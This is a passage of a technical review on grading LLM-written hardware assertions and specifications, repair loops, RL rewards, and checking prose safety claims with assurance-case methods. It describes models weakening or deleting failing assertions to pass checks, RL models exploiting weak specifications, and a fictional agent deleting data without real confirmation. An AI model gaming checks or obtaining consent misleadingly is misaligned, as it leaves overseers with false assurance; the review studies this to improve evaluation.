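| 3 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 46.1% |

Fu and colleagues report the middle two columns, and the last column multiplies them. It shows that fewer than half of all answers at depth 4 are both valid and equivalent. Gemini 3 Flash, the best general-purpose model they tested, trailed SVA Generator on equivalence by 17.5 to 26 points at depths 2 to 4. The errors also get worse with depth. At depth 4, about 20% of SVA Generator's compiled assertions had no relationship to the reference, compared with 29–32% for the general-purpose models.

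These scores measure how well a model translates descriptions into assertions more than how well it reads specifications. GPT-5.2 wrote each description from the reference assertion and had to use the right signals and timing. With this much guidance, which real chip specifications rarely provide, the model being tested has little to interpret and doesn't have to decide what is worth asserting.

The arbiter shows what happens when there is something to interpret. Suppose the hidden reference for client 0 is `req[0] |-> ##[1:3] gnt[0]`, and both graders assume that clients hold their requests:

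| Model's assertion | On the golden arbiter | Against the reference assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `req[0] \|-> ##[1:2] gnt[0]` | Proved | Tightening |
| `req[0] \|-> ##[0:2] gnt[0]` | Proved | Tightening |
| `$rose(req[0]) \|-> ##[1:3] gnt[0]` | Proved | Widening |

The golden arbiter never makes a client wait more than two cycles, so all three assertions hold on it. An equivalence test rejects all three. It should reject `##[1:2]`, which forbids a wait that the specification allows, but `##[0:2]` and `$rose` reflect defensible readings of "grants every request within three cycles". The test's labels don't separate `##[0:2]` from the mistake in `##[1:2]`, because both get the same label.

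### Proving equivalence to a hidden specification

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, extend the equivalence test from single assertions to the full specification of a small program. Their benchmark uses Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. It has 161 problems, adapted from a well-known set of short Python exercises, and each has four steps:

1. The model reads a description in English and writes a formal specification.
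2. It proves that its specification is equivalent to one that a person wrote, which it did not see in step 1.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program satisfies the human-written specification.

The model has to see the human-written specification to complete step 2, but by then it can no longer change its own. In one problem, the task is to add two integers. The hidden specification requires that the result minus x minus y equal 0, a roundabout wording meant to stop models from copying the program out of it. The model's version required the result to equal x + y. It then had to prove a theorem of this form:

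```text
for every program f:
    f meets the hidden specification on all inputs
    if and only if
    f meets the model's specification on all inputs
```

Because the theorem covers every program, it rules out specifications that are too strict or too loose. A similar test for the arbiter could use `a_mutex`, `a_wait_0` and `a_wait_1` as the hidden specification. It would reject `a_mutex` alone, because an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies it. It would also reject any set of assertions that requires client 0 to win ties, because the mirror-image arbiter breaks that rule but meets the hidden specification.

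*VERINA* (2025), which describes a similar benchmark, points out that CLEVER's test assumes the hidden specification is itself sound and complete. People spent an average of 25 minutes writing each hidden specification and another 15 minutes reviewing it, but this was not enough to ensure that it was sound and complete.

In the original experiments, which allowed ten minutes per problem, no model completed all four steps on more than one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran newer models with better tools and more time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, matching the hidden specification on 67 problems and completing all the steps on 59. But they also concluded that 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were wrong. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

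Twenty-one of the faulty specifications came from misreading the English description, and 48 came from mistakes in expressing the requirement in Lean. The most common Lean mistake, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". If some inputs don't meet condition P, no program can satisfy "P and Q" on all inputs. The user on the engineers' forum made much the same mistake by leaving out the implication.

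CLEVER's theorem allows a vacuous pass when no program can meet either specification, because the two are then equivalent regardless of what they require. Sosso and colleagues found two problems in which Claude had proved an equivalence of this kind. One remedy they propose is a witness, meaning that the grader would also require a program that provably meets each specification.

Proving a program correct doesn't reliably expose a bad specification either. Claude wrote programs that provably satisfied the hidden specification for 34 of the flawed problems, usually because the flaw had made the specification too loose.

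Sosso and colleagues found no fault in the hidden specification, or in the definitions it relies on, for 80 problems. Claude's specification matched the hidden one in 65 of them. In 13 of the 15 that were rejected, they judged Claude's specification to be a defensible alternative reading of the English rather than a mistake, and Thakur and colleagues also accepted this judgement. The disagreements were most often about inputs at the edge of the permitted range.

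When Sosso and colleagues gave Claude example inputs and advice on style, the number of matches fell slightly, from 59 to 56. They then asked it to list every admissible reading of the remaining 105 problems. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them, covering 11 problems, matched. By their count, Claude produced a valid specification for 98.8% of all problems. This is weaker evidence than the list of faulty references, because the models judged which specifications were valid and Sosso and colleagues only inspected the results.

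| Hidden reference | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Golden design | Assertions that forbid legitimate alternatives | Defensible readings that the design does not follow, and correct assertions that expose a bug in it |
| Reference assertion | Copies of the reference's own errors and, with partial credit, assertions that cannot fail | Sound but weaker assertions, and other defensible readings |
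| Formal specification | Copies of the reference's own errors, and pairs of specifications that no program can meet | Other defensible readings, and correct specifications when the reference is wrong |

Golden designs are popular partly because they can grade any assertion a model writes, while an equivalence test needs a matching reference assertion.

### Twelve models on 342 modules

*HierSVA* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test with golden designs so far. The test used 342 modules from BaseJump STL, an open-source library of hardware components used in several manufactured chips. Many of the modules contain other modules, up to nine levels deep. When the checker works on an outer module, it assumes the assertions already proved about the modules directly inside it.

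In the main test, the model reads a module's RTL and writes assertions in a single attempt. The prompt tells it to assume that the design has no bugs. The golden design is therefore not hidden at all, and the test measures how well a model can describe working hardware. Nie and colleagues report these averages for twelve models:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Answers that compiled | 67.1% |
| Assertions that the checker proved non-vacuously | 82.1% |
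| Injected faults that the assertions detected | 70.2% |
| Share of the design in the proof core (formal core) | 36.2% |

Every row except the first leaves out answers that the checker could not run. The 70.2% is not directly comparable with the scores on AssertLLM2, where no model caught more than 12% of the mutants in a single run. The models tested on AssertLLM2 had not seen the golden design, and Nie and colleagues also removed faults that they judged assertions could not meaningfully detect.

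The assertions detected 70.2% of the eligible faults, although only 36.2% of the design's statements and signals were in the proof core and a fault outside the core cannot make a proved assertion fail. Both figures can be correct because the faults need not be spread evenly over the design.

The proof rate was a poor measure of the strength of the assertions. GPT-5.5 ranked tenth of the twelve models by proof rate, at 76.8%, but second for both fault detection (84.5%) and the share of the design in its proof core (51.4%). Qwen 3.6 Max had the highest proof rate, 95.2%, but its proof core included only 37.7% of the design.

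Coverage also fell as the modules became more complex. Average proof-core coverage was 75.5% for modules that contain no other modules and 5.9% for modules at depth eight, although the library has only two at that depth.

### Correct and buggy versions

A second test comes closer to grading against a hidden specification. Nie and colleagues assembled 28 pairs, each with a correct and a buggy version of a module. Seven of the bugs come from the library's own history. A language model that was not part of the test inserted the other 21, and experienced verification engineers reviewed every pair. The model under test receives a prose specification and the buggy version, with instructions to follow the specification wherever the two disagree. The checker then runs its assertions on both versions and puts the set into one of three classes:

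| Class | On the correct version | On the buggy version |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-Aligned | No assertion fails | At least one fails |
| Mirror-RTL | No assertion fails | No assertion fails |
| Broken | At least one fails | Either result |

A Spec-Aligned set of assertions passes on the correct version of the design and fails on the buggy one. A Mirror-RTL set passes on both, which suggests that the model copied the code it was shown. A Broken set fails on the correct version, so an engineer could not use it as it stands.

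One of the real bugs was in a repeater, a component that passes data along a chip's internal network. Data that enters on side A should leave on side B, but in the buggy version it left on side A again. An assertion that no data is lost would have passed. GLM 5.1 instead added a counter for the data in transit from A to B and wrote an assertion that side B offers data exactly when the counter is above zero. The checker proved all eight of the model's assertions on the correct version and found counterexamples to six of them on the buggy version.

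That is a Spec-Aligned result, but it doesn't prove the assertions are sound. They would fail on a repeater that held each item for one extra cycle. If the specification allows that delay, the assertions are too strict, and a test with only one correct version cannot reveal the problem.

Twelve models and 28 pairs give 336 combinations. Nie and colleagues could evaluate only 211, because in the other 125 the assertions did not compile or the checker could not run them on both versions. MiniMax M2.7 contributed just one. Each of the 211 sets produced one result on the buggy version and one on the correct version:

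| Version | At least one assertion fails | No assertion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 184 (true positives) | 27 (false negatives) |
| Correct | 122 (false positives) | 89 (true negatives) |

The assertions therefore raised an alarm on 87% of the buggy versions, but also on 58% of the correct ones. Of the 306 alarms, 184 were on buggy versions, a precision of 0.60.

The 122 false positives are the Broken sets, which make up more than half of the sets that Nie and colleagues could evaluate. The other 89 are either Spec-Aligned or Mirror-RTL. The paper doesn't give separate counts for these, but at most 27 are Mirror-RTL, because only 27 missed the bug. Between 62 and 89 are therefore Spec-Aligned, which is 29% to 42% of the sets that could be evaluated, or 18% to 26% of all 336.

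It also follows that the 87% is too high. Spec-Aligned sets account for at most 89 of the 184 true positives, so at least 95 came from sets that also fail on the correct version. In those cases, the failure may have had nothing to do with the bug. By this measure, a set containing one assertion that always fails would be counted as finding every bug. GPT-5-mini found all 13 of the bugs on which it could be evaluated, but its assertions also failed on 10 of the 13 correct versions.

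However, the test penalizes models that write many assertions, because a single bad one makes the whole set Broken. If each assertion had an independent 5% chance of failing on the correct version, a set of 17 would raise a false alarm 58% of the time. An engineer could discard the bad assertions and keep the rest, but would first have to work out which ones were bad.

### How often would an alarm be right?

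The precision of 0.60 depends on the test having equal numbers of correct and buggy designs. If *p* is the share of designs with a bug, *r* the alarm rate on buggy designs and *f* the alarm rate on correct ones, then:

```text
precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

r = 184/211 = 0.872        f = 122/211 = 0.578
```

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 designs have a bug. With the same error rates, the assertions raise about 87 alarms on the buggy designs and about 520 on the 900 correct ones, so only about 14% of the alarms are right. If 10 of the designs have a bug, 1.5% of the alarms are right.

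So an alarm is weak evidence, since it raises the probability of a bug only from 10% to 14%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers it from 10% to about 3%.

Real projects may do better than this, because far more than 10% of designs are likely to have bugs early in development. The false-alarm rate may also be lower in ordinary use, where a model checking a correct design would normally have read that design. In this test, the models read the buggy version, and the checker ran their assertions on a correct version they had not seen. Models that read the correct design would probably still raise some false alarms. In the main test, where they did read the correct RTL, the checker failed to give a non-vacuous proof for about 18% of their assertions, and some of those were false. For half of the alarms to be right when 10% of designs have a bug, the false-alarm rate would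 have to fall from 58% to below 10%.

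## What happens when the model is shown the checker's verdicts?

A model that gets one attempt at its assertions cannot correct even a misspelt signal name. Many systems therefore use a repair loop, in which the model sees the checker's verdicts and revises its work. Nie and colleagues, whose HierSVA benchmark tested twelve models on single attempts, also built a loop of this kind. Each round has four steps:

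1. The model writes a complete file of assertions, with any assumptions they need.
2. The checker tries to prove each assertion. Other tools inject faults into the design and work out which parts of it the proofs needed.
3. An ordinary program turns the tools' logs into a list of problems, such as syntax errors, counterexamples, vacuous passes and undetected faults.
4. The model receives the list and revises the file.

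The loop ends when no problems remain and the assertions pass a separate language model's check that they capture the design's intent. It also ends after a maximum number of rounds, or when the same step blocks progress three times in a row.

### Which errors the verdicts can correct

Syntax errors are the easiest to fix, because the tool rejects the file and reports the cause. A signal name that doesn't exist in the RTL either causes a similar error or leads to a vacuous pass, which the loop can report if it tests for vacuity. The model can use a counterexample to correct timing errors. If it used `|->` where the specification means the next cycle, the trace from a correct design shows the response arriving one cycle later, and the model can switch to `|=>`.

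Mali and Karfa report a proof rate of 39% for SANGAM on their serial port, compared with 11–12% for two generators that have no repair loop. They credit SANGAM's repair loop for the difference, but the three systems also process the specification differently.

A loop that uses only proof verdicts cannot correct an assertion that is provable but encodes the wrong requirement. For example, the earlier assertion that accepts a grant to either client passes in the first round, so the model gets no signal to change it. Zheng and colleagues see a further risk in SANGAM, which explores a branching tree of possible revisions. If such a search selects mainly for proofs, it can favour weak or vacuous assertions.

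### Seven rounds on 40 modules

Nie and colleagues ran five models through their loop for up to seven rounds on the same 40 modules. Compared with single attempts on those modules, the last round had on average 21.1 percentage points more non-vacuous proofs, 10.6 points more detected faults and 13.2 points more of the design in the proof core.

The gain in proofs clearly came from the feedback, but the gain in fault detection may not have. Single attempts detected 53.1% of the faults on average. The loop's first round, before the models had seen any verdicts, already detected 72.3%, and the last round detected 63.7%. The table compares the first round with the last:

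| Model | Files that compiled | Non-vacuous proofs | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.0% → 90.0% | 76.4% → 98.5% | 61.2% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0% → 57.5% | 55.0% → 82.5% | 81.1% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% → 82.5% | 71.9% → 92.3% | 51.8% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% → 92.5% | 79.5% → 90.1% | 72.3% → 81.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.5% → 77.5% | 50.4% → 87.6% | 95.1% → 42.8% |

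GPT-5-mini's sharp drop in fault detection is probably misleading. Fewer than half of its files compiled in the first round, so its last score seems to include many modules that its first score left out. Without GPT-5-mini, average fault detection rises slightly, from 66.6% to 68.9%. Claude's figures are easier to compare because its compile rate was the same in both rounds. It gained 22 points in proofs and almost nothing in fault detection.

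Progress between the first and last rounds was uneven. GPT-5.5 detected 99.4% of the faults in its third round, and its proof rate and core coverage were also higher in that round than in its last. Nie and colleagues found that models tended to respond to a failed assertion by deleting or weakening it. This raised the proof rate but could remove the check that had been catching a fault. When a model later added assertions to catch the fault again, the new ones often failed.

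Changing a failed assertion is often the right response on these modules. They come from a library that several manufactured chips use, so an assertion that fails on one of them is more likely to be wrong than the module is. Changing the assertion does more harm when the design has a bug.

### How three cycles become four

Suppose a designer puts three extra registers between the arbiter's logic and its grant wires, perhaps so that the chip can run at a higher clock speed. Every grant now arrives three cycles later than before. A client that makes a request to an idle arbiter in cycle 5 gets its grant in cycle 9, although the specification requires one by cycle 8. A model that works from the specification writes the correct assertion:

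```systemverilog
req[0] |-> ##[1:3] gnt[0]
```

The checker returns a counterexample with no grant in cycles 6, 7 or 8. In Nie and colleagues' loop, the feedback prompt asks the model to decide whether the design or the assertion is at fault. It then tells the model to modify the assertions until all of them pass non-vacuously, unless it has found a design bug. A model that wrongly blames the assertion has several ways to make the failure disappear:

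| Revision | Result on the slow arbiter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `req[0] \|-> ##[1:4] gnt[0]` | Proved | Allows a fourth cycle |
| `req[0] ##1 req[0] \|-> ##[1:3] gnt[0]` | Proved | Starts counting one cycle late |
| Delete the assertion | No failure remains | Removes the limit for client 0 |
| Assume that `req[0]` is always 0 | Proved vacuously | Excludes every request from client 0 |

A vacuity test catches only the last of these revisions. The first two have ordinary witnesses, so they pass, and an engineer who sees only the final report will find a proved assertion about waiting times.

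The model can arrive at `##[1:4]` without reading the RTL, by allowing one more cycle after each failure. If the designer had added six registers, the same procedure would produce `##[1:7]` after four revisions, and that limit would come entirely from the design. An assertion revised using feedback from the design under test is therefore no longer independent of that design, because each counterexample gives the model information about what the design does.

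The loop optimises for assertions that pass on this design, whereas the engineer wants to know whether the design meets the specification. Passing is a reasonable test if the design is correct, because a sound assertion never fails on a correct design. But an assertion can catch a bug only by failing, so if the design has one, a loop that continues until everything passes will remove the assertions the engineer most needs.

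Mali and Karfa give a small example of assertions that follow a faulty design. A full adder, which adds three bits, should produce a carry when at least two of them are 1. In their faulty version, the carry appears only when the two main inputs are both 1. A language model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty RTL, and only 5 held on the correct adder.

That model worked directly from the code, without a loop. Nie and colleagues did not run their loop on the 28 buggy designs from their other test, so their results do not show how often models relax a correct assertion to fit a bug.

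### Training on proof success

A repair loop changes one set of assertions, but developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If weak assertions score well, the model can learn to write them for every design.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in the reward used for training while the true objective falls. Its experiments compared models trained on an exact reward with models trained on deliberately degraded versions of it. Training on one degraded version led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication run, and the difference was significant in most.

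Something similar can happen when the checker makes no mistakes but the specification is weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model received a formal specification and earned the full reward if its program verified. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

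Tan then inspected the model's answers to the five held-out tasks the training run had logged. In one, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier correctly accepted them. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts.

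Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks for difficulty, for how faithful the specification was and for how much of the solution it gave away, and kept about half of them. Training on these tasks raised the average reward to 24.7% at best, and it had fallen to 9.7% by the end. A larger model, which could make four attempts and see the verifier's messages after each failure, improved from 5.4% of held-out tasks to 31.1%. (The thesis abstract gives the starting point as 9.7%, which is the smaller model's final score.)

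Models that write the specification themselves have an even easier shortcut. In Dafny, `ensures true` promises nothing about a program's result, so every program satisfies it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models to write specifications for existing programs and gave trivial ones like this no reward. Other specifications could earn up to 1 point:

| Condition | Reward |
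|---|---|
| The answer contains usable code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier proves that the program meets the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects impossible results | Up to 0.50, in proportion to the share it rejects |

They produced the impossible results by running each program and altering its output. A program that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], so a good specification should reject 100 for the same list. The specification "The result is at least as large as every number in the list" passes the verifier but accepts 100. Also requiring the result to be in the list rules out 100.

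Huang and colleagues removed parts of this reward in tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the last part, the share of impossible results that the model's specifications rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for a proof, the share rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning. Rewarding strictness alone therefore produced strict specifications that often could not be proved.

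This reward still treats the program as correct. On the slow arbiter, a similar reward would favour an accurate description of the four-cycle delay. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each assertion with a reference assertion instead of a design. A small model writes the assertions without seeing the reference, and a larger model that has seen it provides the corrections. Assertions equivalent to the reference get a weight of 1 in training, weaker ones 0.6, stronger ones 0.4 and all others 0.

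On FVEval's machine-written descriptions, the small model beat its teacher by 7.5 points on assertions with bounded delays. However, the weights would still give 0.6 to an assertion that can never fail, because it would count as "weaker" under these rules, as it would under FVEval's partial credit.

### Keeping the requirement fixed

Using mutants to decide when the loop may stop can discourage the model from deleting or weakening assertions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do this by having the model try again when its mutation score is below 85%. Six designs ended at 90% or more, but four of them had reached their best score in the first round, before the model had seen any missed faults, so the evidence that the feedback helped comes mainly from the other two.

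Testing the assertion against mutants would not restore the arbiter's three-cycle limit. The relaxed assertion `##[1:4]` still catches any mutant that leaves client 0 waiting forever, so it looks useful. But a mutant that removes one of the three extra registers brings every grant back within three cycles, as the specification requires, and the relaxed assertion passes on that mutant too. The loop would count this pass as a missed fault and prompt the model to write an assertion that rejects the corrected design.

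Vacuity filters take little compute and remove some bad revisions. Mali and Karfa recommend sending vacuous assertions back to the model for repair. Nie and colleagues' loop does this, and the average share of vacuous assertions fell from 1.3% in the single attempts to 0.5% in the last round. But `##[1:4]` would also pass this filter.

A more direct protection is to save the assertions before the model sees the design or any verdict that depends on the design's behaviour. Mali and Karfa advise taking requirements only from the specification and using the RTL just to match signal names. The model can still receive syntax errors and a list of valid names, because they reveal almost nothing about what the circuit does. If the model later proposes a change, the checker can compare the new assertion with the saved one. For example, `##[1:3]` implies `##[1:4]` but not the reverse, so the checker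 can flag a change from the first to the second as weaker, and an engineer can require a reason from the specification or its owner.

Models raise more false alarms without feedback from the design. In Nie and colleagues' test on buggy designs, the prompt forbade models from relaxing a property to make it pass on the RTL, and their single attempts raised alarms on 58% of the correct versions. Feedback would remove many of these false alarms, but it could remove correct alarms in the same way. Someone therefore has to compare each failure with the specification, which is the work the feedback loop was supposed to save.

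The final grade should come from a reference that the feedback loop has never used. Nie and colleagues' fault-detection scores do not meet this standard, because the same fault analysis produces both the score and the list of undetected faults used as feedback. Zou and colleagues train with one checker and grade with another, on separate benchmark tasks. Huang and colleagues go further and keep their main benchmark out of both training and the choice between saved versions of the model. Developers who pick the version that scores best on the final reference are optimising for that reference, even if the model is never shown it.

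## Which of these checks work on a safety claim written in prose?

A property checker can't take a prose claim such as "The agent never deletes production data without a user's confirmation" as input. But many of the checks in earlier sections examine a proof's assumptions, its witnesses or the faults it would miss, and a prose claim has counterparts to all three.

Suppose a language model writes the sentence in a safety report and supports it with 200 trials of the agent, none of which contained an unconfirmed deletion. This example and its numbers are fictional.

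### The data-deletion claim, step by step

An engineer would first write down the claim's scope and assumptions. The scope has to name the version of the language model, its tools and permissions, and the databases that count as production. It also has to define "deletes" and "confirmation", and people may dispute those definitions. The assumptions might be that the agent can reach the database only through one tool, that this tool logs every deletion, and that no other program uses the agent's password. Somebody can check each assumption separately, much as an engineer proves `m_hold_1` on the neighbouring block. Assuming that users never tell the agent to stop asking would be an over-constraint, because users get tired of confirmation prompts and the runs in which they complain are probably among the most dangerous.

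Then comes the test for a vacuous pass. A trial can count against the agent only if it contained production data, or a copy that the agent could not tell from the real thing. The agent also needed permission to delete the data and a reason to do so. Someone who goes through the logs might find this:

| Condition | Trials left |
|---|---|
| All trials | 200 |
| The trial contained production data or a convincing copy | 80 |
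| The agent also had permission to delete it | 30 |
| The task also gave the agent a reason to delete it | 6 |

An agent that never asks for confirmation would presumably have passed the other 194 trials too.

The replacement test for assertions also works on prose. Removing the words about confirmation leaves "The agent never deletes production data". If this stricter sentence is also true of all 200 trials, confirmation had no effect on the result.

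A witness is a trial in which the task called for deleting data, the agent asked first, the user agreed, and the agent then deleted the data. Suppose the agent asked in two of the six remaining trials and gave up on the task in the other four. Only those two can be witnesses, and a person should read them because the agent's question may have been misleading. For example, the agent may have asked "Shall I tidy up the old tables?" when the tables held current orders, so the user agreed without knowing what the agent would delete.

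The engineer should also ask for a trial in which the user refuses, because an agent that asks and then deletes the data regardless of the answer would pass every trial in which the user says yes. This trial is useful even though, formally, the claim is trivially true whenever nothing is deleted.

To search for a counterexample, testers write tasks that tempt the agent to skip the question. Suppose a user tells it to free some disk space and not to ask about every file, and it deletes last night's backup of the customer database. As with the arbiter, the trace alone does not show what is wrong:

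- The agent is at fault if the policy requires a separate confirmation for each deletion.
- The claim needs rewording if the owner accepts the user's instruction as confirmation in advance.
- The trial lacked an assumption if the real agent cannot reach the backups, which somebody then has to verify.
- The policy has a gap if nobody has decided whether a backup is production data.

If the testers find no counterexample, they have still tried only some of the possible runs, so the result is weaker than a proof.

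Finally, the engineer plants a fault by removing the confirmation step from a copy of the agent, then repeats the trials. At most six of the 200 results are likely to change. Subtler faults test the records as well as the tasks. For example, a copy might ask for confirmation just after deleting the data, and it will pass if the log records that a user confirmed but not when.

The engineer can also give the faulty copy's logs, which contain unconfirmed deletions, to the language model that wrote the report. If the model writes the same sentence about the faulty copy, the original sentence is no evidence about the original agent.

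### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Safety engineers already have a practice of recording reasons for doubt, or defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, argue that confidence in a claim should grow only as people identify and remove reasons to doubt it. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, each of which has a rough counterpart in hardware:

| Defeater | Target | Example for the agent | Hardware counterpart |
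|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The agent deleted a backup without asking | A counterexample |
| Undermining | The evidence | The trials used last month's version of the agent | A proof about an old version of the RTL |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Only six trials gave the agent a reason to delete | A vacuous pass |

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguities, and logs show no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence. The reviewed design may not be the current one, the review may have been deficient, the logs may be inaccurate, and there may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity. The users may also have been atypical, and so may the conditions. They treat the first four doubts as settled, record the last two as residual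 doubt, and write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six".

On this view, a successful test is "by itself, meaningless" until someone states which doubt it removes. The 194 uninformative trials, for example, remove no doubt about whether the agent asks.

A count of the doubts removed is less convincing than a list of them. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who put tests in a fixed order, each including all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes test 4 has more support than one that stops at test 3, but not by any particular amount. Doubts about a safety claim have no such order, so a language model could list ten doubts about the agent, remove nine trivial ones and report 9|10, even though the remaining doubt is that almost no trial gave the agent a reason to delete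 anything.

Goodenough and colleagues partly accept this point, since they care mainly about the doubts that remain. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts that are easy to dismiss and make an argument look well tested. It recommends recording why each doubt was dismissed, so that a reviewer can check the reason.

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes defeaters, or doubts about a claim, part of the argument itself. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks for a natural-language explanation of why a system has the properties its makers claim, and a systematic search for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) marks each claim true, false or unsupported. A doubt that nobody has investigated makes its claim unsupported, and this status spreads upward to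 the main claim. If an investigation refutes the doubt, the doubt stays in the file as a comment. If it confirms the doubt, somebody has to change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as an insignificant risk.

"Unsupported" is much like a checker's undetermined verdict. But the framework's software counts each step of an argument as sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it, so an argument that nobody has criticised gets the same assessment as one that has survived criticism.

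Bloomfield and colleagues also separate what the evidence measures from what it means. "200 trials contained no unconfirmed deletion" is a measurement, while "the agent asks before it deletes" is a conclusion that somebody draws from it. One way to judge this step is to compare how probable the evidence would be if the conclusion were true and if it were false:

```text
support = log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )
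```

Here E is the evidence and C is the conclusion. A trial without production data has the same outcome whether or not the agent usually asks, so the ratio is 1 and the support is 0. Planting a fault lets us estimate the denominator by experiment, at least for one of the ways C could be false. Bloomfield and colleagues don't insist on numbers, and the comparison is useful even as an informal question.

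The framework does not specify how much doubt is acceptable, so the people who decide on deployment have to set that threshold themselves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The claim has a defeater, but the original argument leaves open whether anyone will fix the problem or accept it as a residual risk.

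### Would a formal argument be better?

Some researchers want to translate the argument itself into logic. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising part of a safety or security argument. The least formal proposals were rules about which boxes in a diagram may connect, and the most formal were full machine-checked proofs. None of the papers gave substantial evidence of a benefit.

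Graydon's main objection is that a proof checker examines the form of an argument but not what its words refer to. From the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a logic program proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The argument about the agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the policy requires a user to confirm every deletion, but the log's `confirmed` field means that the database carried out the command. A formal argument that treats these two kinds of confirmation as the same would prove that a user had agreed to every deletion.

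Real safety arguments seem to fail in ways that a check of logical form alone could miss. Graydon cites a review of three safety arguments that found 45 fallacies of seven kinds, none of them strictly a matter of logical form. In 16 cases the reasons were not appropriate to the claim, and in 10 the language was ambiguous. Formal notation may also exclude managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who need to understand the argument.

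Rushby had already argued, in papers that Graydon discusses, that if machines check the parts of an argument that can be put into logic, experts have more time for the parts that need judgement. Theorem provers had also found subtle flaws in Rushby's own formal proofs, so even careful people make errors of logic. But Rushby presented the benefit of formalisation as a hypothesis and called for experiments, and Graydon credits him as the only one in the survey to do so. According to a later survey, *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), it was still unclear whether formalism increases confidence in an argument.

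Assurance 2.0 answers some of Graydon's concerns. Its claims stay in ordinary English, and its software uses logic mainly to work out which claims have support. People judge whether each step is convincing and attach a defeater if it is not. This keeps the argument readable, but only a person can catch the confusion over `confirmed`.

The objection is weaker against the checks on the data-deletion claim, because none of them needs a formula. They compare the claim with what happened in the trials, and someone reading a witness could well notice that no user had agreed to anything. But Graydon's demand for evidence applies to these checks too. None of these works measures whether asking for witnesses and planting faults finds more errors in prose claims than careful reading does.

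### Language models as authors and critics

Researchers who test language models on safety arguments have trouble grading the answers. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works for NASA, eight of which studied how well the models performed. Four works quizzed a model about notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Six tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one of these, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that its answers completely matched more than half of the human-written defeaters.

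Graydon and Lehman give two reasons not to generalise from such results. The examples came from papers older than the models, so the models may have been trained on them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that the studies had not shown that the method works. The models in those studies are now old, so the review is better evidence about the test methods than about what current models can do.

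Matching defeaters to a human answer also gives no credit for a valid doubt that the human missed. Experts can instead judge each defeater directly, but they disagree. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 model-written defeaters from a 2024 study. The defeaters challenge two industrial safety arguments, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Two reviewers scored how well each defeater described the flaw, its location and the reason it matters. They gave 0 for an absent or unacceptable description, 1 for a generic one, and 2 for one that was specific and reasonable.

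The table gives their agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Location | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Reason | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The reviewers disagreed less than the negative figure suggests. They gave the same score to 42 of 75 reasons, or 56%, but because both gave most reasons the top score, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57%. Even so, a single reviewer's score is clearly a poor reference.

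Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the defeaters that the reviewers agreed on. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84, so it can imitate the two reviewers fairly well where they agree. This result does not show that their shared judgement was right, and the scoring scale does not measure whether the flaw exists in the car or the collider.

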